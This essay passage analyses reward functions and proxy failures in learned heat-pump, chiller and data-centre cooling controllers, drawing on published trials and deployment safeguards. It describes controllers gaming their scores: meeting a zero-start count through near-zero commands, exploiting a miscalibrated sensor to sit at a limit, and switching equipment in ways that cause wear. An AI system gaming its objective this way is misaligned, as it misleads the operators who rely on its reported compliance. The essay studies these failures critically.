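| 100 kW | 0.5 | 7.5°C |
| 200 kW | 0 | 5°C |
| 300 kW | −0.5 | 2.5°C |
| 400 kW | −1 | 0°C |

The penalty for heat therefore stops increasing soonest when the servers are busiest and the room is most likely to overheat. At 400 kW and above, the reward is −1 at every temperature, so a controller can't learn anything from it. Li and colleagues elsewhere describe a site whose heat load grows from 700 to 900 kW as its operators add servers. If P is in watts, this formula would be useless there, although the system is meant to write rewards that still work when the number of servers changes.

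Designers often clip rewards so that a few extreme values don't upset the training. But clipping also means that one very large error can reduce the total reward less than steady moderate ones. At 100 kW, a room that is always six degrees off target earns −0.7 per step. A room that is on target half the time and twelve degrees off the other half has the same average error but earns −0.25 per step. Without clipping, both would earn −0.7. Clipping therefore favours the room with larger temperature swings, although in the field data on disks and servers, swings seemed to matter more than the average temperature.

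The flat floor also brings back the problem that IBM's band penalty had solved. Once the reward has hit the floor, a controller gets the same reward whether the room gets slightly better or slightly worse. As with the bell, the target still earns the highest reward, but the controller may need more training to find it.

One advantage of including the servers' own power is that a controller trained on this formula loses reward when warm air makes the server fans speed up, whereas the same extra power would improve the PUE. The disadvantage is that the controller also gains reward when the servers do less computing. Putting off 40 kW of work raises the reward as much as bringing the room one degree closer to the target, even before counting any reduction in cooling power. In the task for which the language model wrote this reward, the controller could only set the supply-air temperature and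 the fan flow, so it could not put off work. A controller in another system that reused the formula might be able to. Li and colleagues cite an earlier system, DeepEE, which schedules computing jobs and controls the cooling together.

All of this follows from the formula alone, and Li and colleagues don't report seeing it. In their simulations, DCoPilot's average temperature violation was below 0.2°C in all five groups of tasks, so its rooms can't have spent much time near the floor. The selection process probably helped, because the system measures temperature violations separately from the reward before keeping a formula. A formula that let the rooms overheat at the extremes would have ranked badly.

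When the researchers withheld the results at the extremes from the language model, the average violation rose from 0.01°C to 1.42°C in the task that the printed formula was written for. But in one of the tasks that included the outdoor plant, the average violation was slightly lower without those results, at 0.07°C compared with 0.18°C.

The comparison with other methods shows more about proxies than the printed formula does. Li and colleagues scored energy use by PUE, where lower is better, and reported it alongside the average temperature violation. The results for the simplest task, with one server room, were as follows.

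| Method | Average violation | PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes conventional control code | 0.05°C | 1.75 |
| Language model chooses each action itself | 5.90°C | 1.60 |
| Language model writes a reward for one fixed situation | 1.18°C | 1.72 |
| DCoPilot | 0.01°C | 1.63 |

The controller with the lowest PUE missed its temperature limits by almost six degrees on average. In the two tasks set in a second server room, the lowest PUE again came with an average violation of more than three degrees. Each time, an operator who chose by PUE would have picked a controller that failed at its main job. The language model that chose its own actions wasn't trained on a reward, so it can't have hacked one. Li and colleagues attribute its failure to inconsistent decisions from one step to the next.

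### How much the weight matters

All three rewards depend on weights chosen by a person or a program. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial. It adds that researchers usually report a single value, so readers can't tell what effect a different value would have had.

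To find out, they trained controllers at twelve weights in a simulated Brussels house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The reward subtracted both energy use and the weight w multiplied by the number of degrees outside a comfort band, so a higher weight favoured comfort, whereas in the machine-room model it favoured saving power. Energy use was measured relative to a reference of 0.5 kWh per square metre per day, which for a house of 192 m² is a steady 4 kW. A weight of 1 therefore made one degree worth 4 kW, and the twelve weights, from 0.02 to 2, made a degree worth between 80 W and 8 kW.

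Most of the weight's effect on energy use came between about 0.05 and 0.4, or 0.2 to 1.6 kW per degree. Above that range, raising the weight improved comfort very little. The energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold, and the controllers behaved much like ones that had the comfort band as a constraint.

Liebeskind and colleagues ran the same test with three algorithms, two that learned by trial and error and one that planned ahead with a model of the house. At the largest weight, their energy use differed by at most 2%. Switching between a weighted penalty and a strict limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%. In this house, the weight and the form of the limit mattered more than the algorithm, though papers on learned control tend to present a new algorithm and mention the weight only briefly.

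The result comes from one heated house, and its details may not apply to server rooms, but it suggests that a reward's weight on temperature can be too low or too high. If it is too low, the controller gives up comfort for small energy savings, as it would under the linear reward if it were free to act on it. If it is too high, the controller uses almost any amount of energy to hold a narrow temperature target, as IBM's reward requires.

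### Has a simulated controller exploited its score?

In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of control methods for heating and cooling, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) warn that a learned controller "maximises the reward exactly as written". They say this is why Biemann, Scheller and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of model-free reinforcement learning algorithms for continuous HVAC control*, repeated their tests with different reward functions and weather. That study compared four learning algorithms in a simulated two-room data centre. The best cut energy use by about 15% while keeping temperatures acceptable. The review describes the savings and the checks on their robustness, but doesn't mention a controller that gamed the temperature or energy terms of its reward.

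Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a ventilation controller whose reward penalises only the squared difference between the temperature and 22°C, so it has no incentive to keep the air fresh. To prevent the controller from exploiting this gap, its designers added fixed rules that override it whenever it would let carbon dioxide rise above 1,000 parts per million.

Poor results in simulation can also come from poor training. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), a set of benchmark tests in Sinergym, reports reward, power and comfort violations separately. In a five-zone building, hand-written rules earned more reward than any of the three learned controllers in all three climates tested. In the cool climate, for example, the rules scored −0.198 and the best learned controller −0.226. The learned controllers' lower rewards point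 to poor training rather than drift. An exploit would combine a high reward with a bad result for power or comfort, which separate reporting makes visible.

Yang and colleagues write that learned controllers often switch physical equipment rapidly back and forth, which is the closest thing to a recorded exploit in these simulations. This may bring small short-term gains, but it wears out valves, dampers and motors, and a reward made of comfort and energy doesn't include that wear.

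They measured the switching in a simulated office in Hebei, China, where each controller set seven fan units to one of four speeds every five minutes. Their index adds up the squared changes in speed, so it equals 7 if every fan moves by one setting. The nine comparison controllers, eight of them trained by reinforcement learning, averaged between 8.4 and 12.9 per step.

Yang and colleagues then added a penalty for changing speed, much as other designers penalise a heat pump for every compressor start. The index for the nine controllers fell to between 4.0 and 5.3, but their energy use rose by 3 to 9% and discomfort rose in eight of them. The researchers' own controller, which predicts how the building will behave if nothing changes, cut its switching by 69% with almost no effect on energy or comfort.

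Some of the switching may have been earning reward, which would explain the higher energy use. The extra term may also have made the controllers harder to train, and with three training runs for each, some of the differences are within the noise. If the first explanation is right, the controllers had been saving a few percent of energy by causing equipment wear that their reward didn't account for.

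## A heat pump charged for every compressor start

A reward that counts only comfort and energy leaves out the wear that switching causes. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) therefore subtracted a cost in euros from the reward for each compressor start. Their heat pump heats a house, but it works like a chiller, and the control problem is much the same.

While a compressor is off, refrigerant drifts to the colder parts of the circuit, carrying some of the oil with it, and the pressures on the two sides even out. After each start, the machine runs inefficiently until normal conditions return, and its moving parts may at first be short of oil. Ahmed and colleagues call the number of starts a primary driver of wear and eventual failure. The simplest heat pumps can only run at full power or stop, so in mild weather they switch on and off repeatedly. An inverter-driven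 heat pump can vary its compressor's speed, so it can meet a small demand by running slowly and continuously.

### The price of a start

Every 15 minutes the controller sends a command between 0 (off) and 1 (full capacity), and receives the reward

r = −(discomfort + electricity + wear).

Discomfort is the number of degrees outside a comfort band multiplied by the hours spent there. Electricity is the bill in euros. Wear is €0.0133 per start, which is the price of a replacement compressor, about €2,000, divided by the 150,000 starts it is rated for. Starts less than an hour apart incur a surcharge.

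The three terms each have a weight of 1, so one degree-hour of discomfort counts as much as €1 of electricity or 75 starts. At about 24 cents per kilowatt-hour, €1 buys roughly 4 kWh, so each degree outside the band counts as much as drawing about 4 kW. That is well above the 1.6 kW at which Liebeskind and colleagues found that comfort largely stopped improving, in what appears to be the same house. The penalty for a start is much smaller, equivalent to 56 watt-hours, which a heat pump drawing 2 kW uses in under two minutes.

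A controller can avoid the wear charge by never running the compressor, but then the house gets cold and the discomfort term grows. It can also avoid the charge by never stopping the compressor, which is how an inverter-driven heat pump should behave. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know whether a learning algorithm would find the second solution.

### One reward, two controllers

They trained one controller with each of two common algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC adds a bonus for varied actions and reuses experience from earlier in training. PPO learns only from recent experience and limits how far the policy can change in one update. Both controllers had the same reward, observations and network sizes, and trained for five million steps.

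Ahmed and colleagues trained the controllers in a surrogate, a fast approximate model of the house. They took it from *Learning from Less* (Dixit, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which tested the modelling method on two standard exercises, driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft, but not on a heat pump. Ahmed and colleagues describe the surrogate as uncalibrated, so they tested the finished controllers in BOPTEST, an open framework that compares building controllers in more detailed simulations.

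The two 14-day test periods run from 17 to 31 January (peak) and from 19 April to 3 May (typical), according to *TreeC* (Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2023), which used the same BOPTEST house. The baseline is the controller built into the test house.

| Period | Controller | Starts per day | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Baseline | 1.07 | 8.38 | – |
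| January | SAC | 0 | 0.78 | +11.5% |
| January | PPO | 4.29 | 6.88 | −31% |
| April | Baseline | 1.50 | 9.45 | – |
| April | SAC | 0 | 6.32 | +53% |
| April | PPO | 2.64 | 9.09 | −38% |

SAC made no starts in either period and reduced January's discomfort by 90.7%. The change would feel smaller than that percentage suggests, because 8.38 degree-hours spread over the 206 hours the family is at home during the fortnight averages 0.04 degrees. The 11.5% cost increase that Ahmed and colleagues emphasise also applies only to January. In April, SAC cost 53% more than the baseline and reduced discomfort by a third.

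The PPO controller kept the compressor off 61% of the time in January and 82% in April, and often ran it at full capacity when it was on. It cost less because it provided less heat. Ahmed and colleagues say it left the house cold, and its January discomfort was almost nine times SAC's, although slightly lower than the baseline's.

### What counted as running

The wear formula treats the compressor as running whenever the command is above 0.001, or 0.1% of full capacity. For this 15 kW heat pump, that is roughly 15 W of heat. SAC's commands fell as low as 0.007 in January and 0.001 in April. Ahmed and colleagues put the lowest stable output of a real inverter-driven machine at 10 to 20% of capacity, so in both periods SAC sent some commands that such a machine couldn't follow.

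More than half of SAC's commands in April must have been below 20% of capacity. The mean command for that period was 0.098, and no command can be negative. If half the commands had been 0.2 or higher, the mean would have been at least 0.1.

A real heat pump that received such a command might stop, then start again when the command next rose above the minimum. Or it might keep running at its minimum. If that minimum were 20%, its average output in April would have been more than twice what SAC's controller commanded, in weather that needed little heating.

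The simulated heat pump can run at any commanded speed, however low. The house's documentation, published by OpenModelica, gives a range from 0 to 1 with no minimum running speed, and the fan and water pump operate at any signal above zero. The compressor model, *IDEAS.Fluid.HeatPumps.Compressors.ScrollCompressor*, scales refrigerant flow with speed, and its OpenModelica description doesn't mention any start-up effects.

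Ahmed and colleagues counted the baseline's starts differently, inferring them from its electricity use and treating its heat pump as on when it drew more than 50 W. A fair count would apply one threshold to all three controllers. The baseline is a tougher comparison than an on-off thermostat, because it too varies the compressor's speed.

Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, calling their threshold "permissive" because a controller only has to hold a near-zero output to register as on. They suggest a threshold of 10 to 20% as a stricter test. They could get a first answer by recounting the starts in their recorded commands with that threshold. A full test would need a simulated heat pump that cannot run below its minimum output, because each stop would change the room's temperature and therefore the later commands.

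SAC's zero starts in April thus come largely from the definition. January is harder to judge because the published averages and ranges don't show how often the command crossed a realistic minimum. The mean command was 0.287, so a real machine could probably have run without a break for much of the fortnight, and might have started less often than under the baseline. SAC's advantage over PPO is more likely to hold under a stricter count in January than in April.

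### How much the charge mattered

Ahmed and colleagues argue that SAC's savings outweigh its extra running cost. They calculate that its controller avoided 15 starts in January, worth €0.20, and added €0.10 to the electricity cost. The €0.10 is almost certainly a cost per square metre. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, which defines BOPTEST's measures, divides both cost and energy by floor area, and Ruddick and colleagues report costs for this house in euros per square metre. The energy figure also makes no sense as a total, because it would mean that the baseline heated a family house through two weeks of January on 3.5 kWh, an average of about 10 W.

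The house has a floor area of 192 m², so SAC's controller spent about €20 more, a hundred times the value of the wear it avoided. In April it spent about €42 more to avoid €0.28 of wear.

Ruddick and colleagues' results suggest that better comfort didn't require higher spending. They used an evolutionary search to produce a simple decision tree, which held the room at about 21.2°C, just above the lower comfort limit. Averaged over both test periods and three electricity tariffs, the tree cost about €34 less per fortnight than the baseline and had 5.6 fewer degree-hours of discomfort. They measured only cost and discomfort, so the tree's effect on compressor starts is unknown.

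The totals below add up the reward's three terms for each controller, using the corrected costs. They are penalties, so lower is better. They leave out the surcharge for starts close together, because Ahmed and colleagues don't state its size.

| Period | Baseline | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 183 | 195 | 129 |
| April | 89 | 127 | 59 |

PPO has the best total in both periods and SAC the worst. Wear adds less than 1 to any total. In January, PPO's controller saved about €53 on electricity over the baseline, while the wear charge for its 60 starts was €0.80. Its frequent switching therefore fits the reward as written, and SAC fell short of the optimum. The totals may have differed in training, which used a surrogate rather than the BOPTEST house, but the wear charge would have to be far larger to matter as much as the electricity bill.

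Ahmed and colleagues don't report a run without the wear charge, and they leave varying its weight to future work. Without that comparison, there is little reason to think the charge caused SAC's steady running. SAC's controller technically met the definition of zero starts, but the charge was probably too small to have led it to exploit the threshold.

The charge may be small because starts matter little at these rates. A compressor rated for 150,000 starts would take about 380 years to reach that limit at the baseline's January rate, and almost a century even at PPO's. If frequent starts do shorten this compressor's life, a charge of €0.0133 is far too low.

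### Why the algorithms behaved differently

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms. They argue that SAC's bonus for varied actions makes it less likely to settle at fully on or fully off, while PPO can more easily mix the two extremes. They don't report repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

Other experiments show that SAC can learn to switch between extremes. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) tested several algorithms, including SAC and PPO, on simulated movement tasks, and found that controllers often came to choose extreme actions even when intermediate ones were available. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026), standard SAC performed within a few percent of a hand-tuned on-off controller on a task that rewards such switching.

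A more mundane explanation lies in how each algorithm keeps its commands between 0 and 1. A neural network can output any number, u. SAC usually passes it through a smooth curve,

command = (tanh u + 1)/2,

which approaches zero but never quite reaches it. The command falls below 0.001 only when u is below about −3.45. PPO, in its usual form in the software library that Ahmed and colleagues used, simply cuts off anything outside the range, so every negative u becomes exactly 0. It is therefore much easier for PPO to produce a command that the wear formula counts as off.

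*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a simulated walking task with 80 muscles. With the cut-off, PPO put 89% of its commands within 5% of a limit. The team then replaced the cut-off with a smooth curve and changed only how they calculated the bonus for varied actions. The share of commands near a limit was 71% when they calculated the bonus on the network's raw output and 19% when they calculated it on the final command, as SAC does. All these controllers used PPO, so an implementation detail can produce much of the contrast that Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the type of algorithm. Training PPO on the heat pump with SAC's smooth curve and bonus would show whether this detail did so there.

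### Limiting starts directly

Some designers limit switching with a constraint instead of a penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a controller that can change its command only twice an hour. A heated floor responds so slowly that more frequent changes would have little effect. The study leaves a penalty for compressor starts to future work.

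*Holding the Cold* (2026) applies a stricter rule to industrial refrigeration. Once a compressor starts, it must stay on for a minimum time and remove at least a minimum amount of heat while it is on. These compressors are most efficient at full load, so a simple strategy is to run one at full load for the whole minimum time, cool the rooms below their temperature limit, and then leave it off while they slowly warm. A controller that avoided every start by running a compressor continuously at low load would waste energy. It also couldn't hold the near-zero output that kept SAC's count at zero, because the model doesn't allow a running compressor to go below the minimum load.

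## Learned controllers in Google's data centres and two commercial chiller plants

Google's engineers tested learned software for controlling cooling in the company's own data centres from 2016, and later tried a similar controller in two commercial chiller plants. Both times, they set the controller to minimise energy use while keeping temperature within a limit. The model machine room had the same arrangement when it warmed to 27°C and stayed there.

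### From adviser to controller

The 2016 system only gave advice, which plant operators reviewed and carried out by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the average future PUE. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the engineers could check whether a recommendation that lowered PUE would break an operating limit.

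In a live data centre, the advice cut cooling energy by 40% and the overhead that PUE measures by 15%, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.085 and save about 1.4% of the building's electricity. If a warmer room made the servers' own fans draw an extra 1.5% of computing power, that would cancel the whole saving, but the PUE would still improve.

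The software probably didn't save energy by letting the data centre get too hot, because the temperature limits stayed where they were. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Gao recalled that the software kept to the operators' existing limits on temperature, pump speed and how quickly a chiller could turn on and off. He had helped design the cooling plant, but when he and the operators at an Iowa site saw the recommendations, they thought the software had "learned the wrong thing". They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell. Strange settings are therefore weak evidence of drift, because even an engineer who knew the plant well couldn't tell a useful discovery from a mistake without testing it.

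Evans and Gao illustrated the result with a single typical day, on which the PUE dropped when operators followed the advice and rose when they stopped. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues later criticised the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Following the advice took the operators a lot of effort, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that every five minutes it predicted how different actions would affect energy use, then chose the one that minimised energy within the safety limits. It had eight safeguards:

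- The software discarded any action it had low confidence in.
- It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the plant's local control system checked the chosen one again.
- The engineers kept the cloud software in constant communication with the plant.
- They monitored the system continuously for broken limits.
- If it broke one, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state.
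- The switch was gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- Conventional rules stood ready to take over.
- Operators could override the software at any time.

Most of these safeguards protect against a controller that is uncertain, loses its connection or breaks a written limit. They protect less well against a controller that is confident and meets every limit while a sensor is wrong or a necessary limit is missing. The plant then depends on an operator noticing the problem and stepping in.

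Gamble and Gao also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings for safety and reliability. This made extremal failure less likely, because the controller couldn't go far into conditions where its past data no longer applied. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The reported improvement over the plants' past efficiency, measured by electricity used per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removed), grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. A comparison with the past can't separate the controller's effect from changes in weather or equipment. The seasons may also have contributed to the increase, since the chart starts in September 2017 and one operator singled out the controller's use of winter conditions to make colder water than normal.

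Electricity per ton is also a ratio, with a weakness similar to PUE's. A plant that delivers 1,000 tons at 0.60 kW each uses 600 kW. If it delivers 1,100 tons at 0.57 kW each, its efficiency improves by 5% but it uses 627 kW, and the building may not need the extra cooling. If the controller minimised total energy, as Gamble and Gao describe, its objective didn't reward overcooling, but readers couldn't have detected overcooling from the percentage they published.

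*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count these systems as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that Google used a reinforcement-learning controller rather than ordinary predictive control. The distinction matters little for drift, because any program that searches for the action with the best predicted score can exploit errors in the score or the prediction.

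### Energy as the score, comfort as a limit

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give a much fuller account of a controller similar to the one in Google's data centres. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. One of their two plants cooled several university buildings, and the other cooled a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Demand varied more than in a data centre because people came and went. The controller also had to coordinate several chillers.

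The reward at each step was the negative of the energy the chiller plant had used in five minutes. At one site, the controller could set the water temperature at each of three chillers between 40 and 52°F. It could also change the cooling-tower temperature, the water flow and pressure, and the number of pumps and towers running. Switching everything off would maximise this reward, so the limits had to cover everything else the building managers cared about.

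The controller had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on measurements. A limit on an action might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42°F, which the controller could always meet by never sending a higher number. A limit on a measurement might require the supply water to stay at or below 45°F, which no one could guarantee in advance because the water temperature also depends on the weather and the building.

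Luo and colleagues considered adding penalties to the reward function for measurements that went outside their limits, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. This is understandable, since a penalty's weight can greatly change a controller's behaviour. Strict limits removed the need for penalty values, but someone still had to choose the 83 limits.

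The reward also covered only the chiller plant, so it left out any extra power that the air handlers' fans draw when the chilled water is warmer. Luo and colleagues don't report the fans' energy use, so the savings they report are for the plant and might be smaller for the buildings as a whole. The limit on supply-water temperature restricts how much work the controller could shift to the fans.

### How the controller chose its settings

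Many reinforcement-learning systems train a network to output an action directly. This one searched for an action every five minutes, in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each combination over the next 15 minutes. Each network predicted the plant's average power and the highest or lowest value of each measurement that had a limit.
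3. The controller discarded any combination whose pessimistic prediction broke a limit. For an upper limit u, it kept only those with μ + ασ ≤ u.
4. From the rest, it chose the combination with the lowest pessimistic energy, μ + ασ.

Here μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the predictions differ. Luo and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict 44.4°F on average. If σ is 0.4, the pessimistic prediction is 44.8°F and the controller keeps the action. If σ is 0.8, the pessimistic prediction is 45.2°F and the controller discards the action.

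The same rule applies to energy. An action predicted to use 500 kW, with a standard deviation of 10 kW, counts as 510 kW. One predicted to use 490 kW, with a standard deviation of 30 kW, counts as 520 kW, so the controller chooses the first even though its predicted power is higher.

Pessimism counteracts regressional Goodhart. The lowest of 100,000 predictions is probably an underestimate, like the lowest reading among the forty thermometers. The ten networks had the same design but differed in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and vary more in unfamiliar ones, so adding the spread penalises the predictions most likely to be wrong.

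If the controller had always been pessimistic, it would rarely have tried anything new, so in 5% of its decisions it picked at random from the actions that passed the limits, favouring those with a low value of μ − ασ. In the example, the uncertain action would count as 460 kW and the familiar one as 490 kW, so the controller would be more likely to pick the uncertain one. Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on the data collected so far.

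The controller's predictions reached only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for some decisions. For example, chillers were not allowed to cycle more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the controller would have had to know whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues instead wrote rules to decide how many chillers ran, and let the learned part choose the other settings. This limited compressor starts directly, without relying on a penalty like the one in the heat-pump study.

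### The trials

Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

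The learned controller broke the limits on measurements about as often as the rule-based controller did. The engineers had already tuned the rule-based controller while preparing the buildings, so it was probably a stronger baseline than the controller in an average plant.

Part of the saving came from the learned controller often running the cooling towers harder to supply colder water to the chillers' condensers. The towers used more electricity, but the chillers' use fell by a larger amount. A reward based on tower energy alone would have discouraged this. Savings were largest in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had spare capacity and the controller had more choices.

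Savings also grew during the trials. Luo and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather. They couldn't test changes to the software separately, because each plant could run only one controller at a time and conditions kept changing.

Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This is sensible, but it could hide one kind of gaming. A controller that looks only 15 minutes ahead can save energy by letting the water and the buildings warm up, leaving the next controller to remove the stored heat. If the next controller does this within the excluded two hours, the comparison omits the extra energy it uses. Luo and colleagues don't report any such effect, and the temperature limits would have kept it small.

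### When two thermometers disagree

Each chiller in a water-cooled plant holds its setpoint using a sensor that measures the temperature of the water leaving it. A separate sensor measures the water temperature in the common supply pipe. Luo and colleagues describe cases where the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F and the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor.

When the chiller was set to 45°F, the supply sensor measured the water at 43°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, so that the sensor read 45°F, exactly at the limit, and the chiller did less work. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller found and describe it as a correction for a miscalibrated sensor.

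It is a correction only if the supply sensor is right. In every row below, that sensor reads 43°F at the lower setpoint and 45°F at the higher one, but the actual temperature depends on which sensor is wrong.

| Accurate sensor | Actual water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | Actual water temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Supply sensor | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller's sensor | 45°F | 47°F |
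| Neither (each is 1°F out) | 44°F | 46°F |

If the chiller's sensor is accurate, the old setpoint was already at the limit and the new one exceeds it by two degrees. The buildings then get warmer water than their managers intended, and warmer water removes less moisture from the air. The controller records the same energy saving and compliance with the limit whether or not the sensor is accurate.

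Pessimism doesn't help here, because all ten networks learned from the same supply sensor, so their predictions can agree perfectly even when it reads two degrees too low. The automatic checks for broken limits use the same reading, so they wouldn't detect the problem either.

Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that chiller sensors were at fault. A chart elsewhere in the paper compares chiller readings with supply readings when only one chiller was running, and the readings jump when someone recalibrated the chiller sensors. This suggests the staff at that plant trusted the supply sensor more. However, the paper doesn't mention an independent check of the supply sensor in the 45°F example.

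Luo and colleagues also point out that perfectly calibrated sensors could differ because they are in slightly different places. Location is unlikely to explain this gap when a single chiller is running, because chilled water usually warms slightly in the pipes, which would make the supply reading higher than the chiller's. The chiller sensor could well have been the faulty one, but a third thermometer in the supply pipe would have provided much better evidence.

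The controller exploited an existing sensor error by choosing the setting that earned more reward because of it. This isn't tampering by Everitt and colleagues' test, since the controller did not change how either sensor worked. If the supply sensor had instead read two degrees too high, the controller would have had to make the water colder than necessary, wasting energy but keeping the buildings safe.

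Even a genuine correction can become outdated. If a technician fixed the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F and break the limit. The controller would then have to learn the new relationship from only about 300 examples a day. Luo and colleagues list such jumps in calibration among the reasons learning was difficult.

### Finding out what the managers meant

The engineers had trouble with the prediction networks before the reward became a major concern. Early versions predicted energy use well, but their predictions often didn't depend on the settings the controller was supposed to choose. The training data came from the rule-based controller, which had kept many settings the same throughout. A network could therefore predict energy use accurately from the other readings alone, but it couldn't help the controller decide whether to run one chiller or two.

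Prediction accuracy turned out to be a poor proxy for usefulness in control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy a plant saves.

Luo and colleagues responded with what they call model unit tests. They used past data and the advice of cooling experts to list a few dozen relationships that a good model should reproduce. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. For each test, the engineers took a real situation, changed one setting and compared the model's predicted effect with the expected one. In one test, the chillers started at 42°F and the engineers moved the setpoint by half a degree in each direction.

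The engineers combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to use a new model. To improve the score, they cut the number of sensor readings from 176 to 50 and used separate sub-networks for different predictions. They also stopped training on the rule-based controller's data, although they had about ten times as much of it, because the learned controller's own data covered a wider range of settings. They accepted that ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse.

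A model can pass these tests and still be wrong about relationships the experts didn't think of. The combined score is also a proxy, and repeatedly choosing models by it could favour ones that happen to do well on the few dozen relationships tested. Luo and colleagues don't report this happening. The score is still a much better guide than prediction error, because it tests what the controller uses the model for.

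The limits also needed work. Facility managers could recognise when something was wrong, but they had never had to write every requirement as an inequality. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the controller with no permitted action. The engineers traced these conflicts and worked with Trane to resolve them.

They also regularly compared the decisions of the learned and rule-based controllers. Several times they found that the rule-based controller had taken an action the learned one would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. In other cases a limit was so tight that both controllers broke it.

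All these corrections loosened limits that were too strict or conflicted with each other. Such limits are relatively easy to find, because they leave the controller with no options or stop it from doing something that the old rules do safely. A missing limit is harder to notice, because the controller just saves more energy. The paper describes no harm from a missing limit, but its methods were better suited to finding excessive ones.

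Bad data could also change the effect of a limit. The engineers found stuck sensors, sensors with physically impossible readings, and sensors whose units didn't match those used in the limits. Automatic checks caught many of the problems during live control, but the team found others only by watching performance closely or after the plant had rejected the controller.

The plant automatically returned to its old rules if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either the researchers or Trane could also switch the controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and only a person at Trane could turn it back on. This arrangement is effective against breakdowns, but it wouldn't respond if a faulty sensor reported warm water as cold.

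Every author worked for DeepMind, Google or Trane, so the builders were assessing their own system. Still, they alternated controllers from day to day, which makes the result more convincing than a comparison with past performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes them as two live experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout.

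### Later deployments

In a 2024 engineering post, Meta described a learned controller that it had been testing at one data-centre region since 2021. The buildings draw in outside air and cool it by evaporating water when necessary. The controller sets how much air the supply fans deliver, while conventional systems handle temperature and humidity. Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator because training it on working servers could have exposed them to unsafe settings.

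Meta reports that the fans used 20% less energy on average and the site used 4% less water. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a steady airflow reduction of about 7% would cut fan energy by 20%. Meta's post compares the controller's airflow with what the conventional system would have set, but doesn't describe a trial on alternate days.

Cutting the supply of air could make the servers' own fans work harder, and Meta's fan figure doesn't include them. To prevent overheating, Meta's engineers aimed to limit the temperature rise in the aisle where servers draw in air, or keep that aisle at a higher pressure than the hot aisle so that exhaust air doesn't leak back. Meta says temperatures stayed within specification, but that specification allows air at up to 85°F (about 29°C) and 80% relative humidity, which is warmer and damper than ASHRAE recommends.

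In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a controller that learns from existing records. They report that in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, it reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without violating any safety or operational limits. Some of the researchers work for Global Data Solutions, so this is again partly a company's account of its own project.

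Gao left Google and co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for industrial plants. He told Sequoia Capital that a trial at a chiller plant at a Merck vaccine factory in Pennsylvania had cut the plant's energy use by 16%. That figure is a supplier's claim about a customer, given without the details needed to check it.

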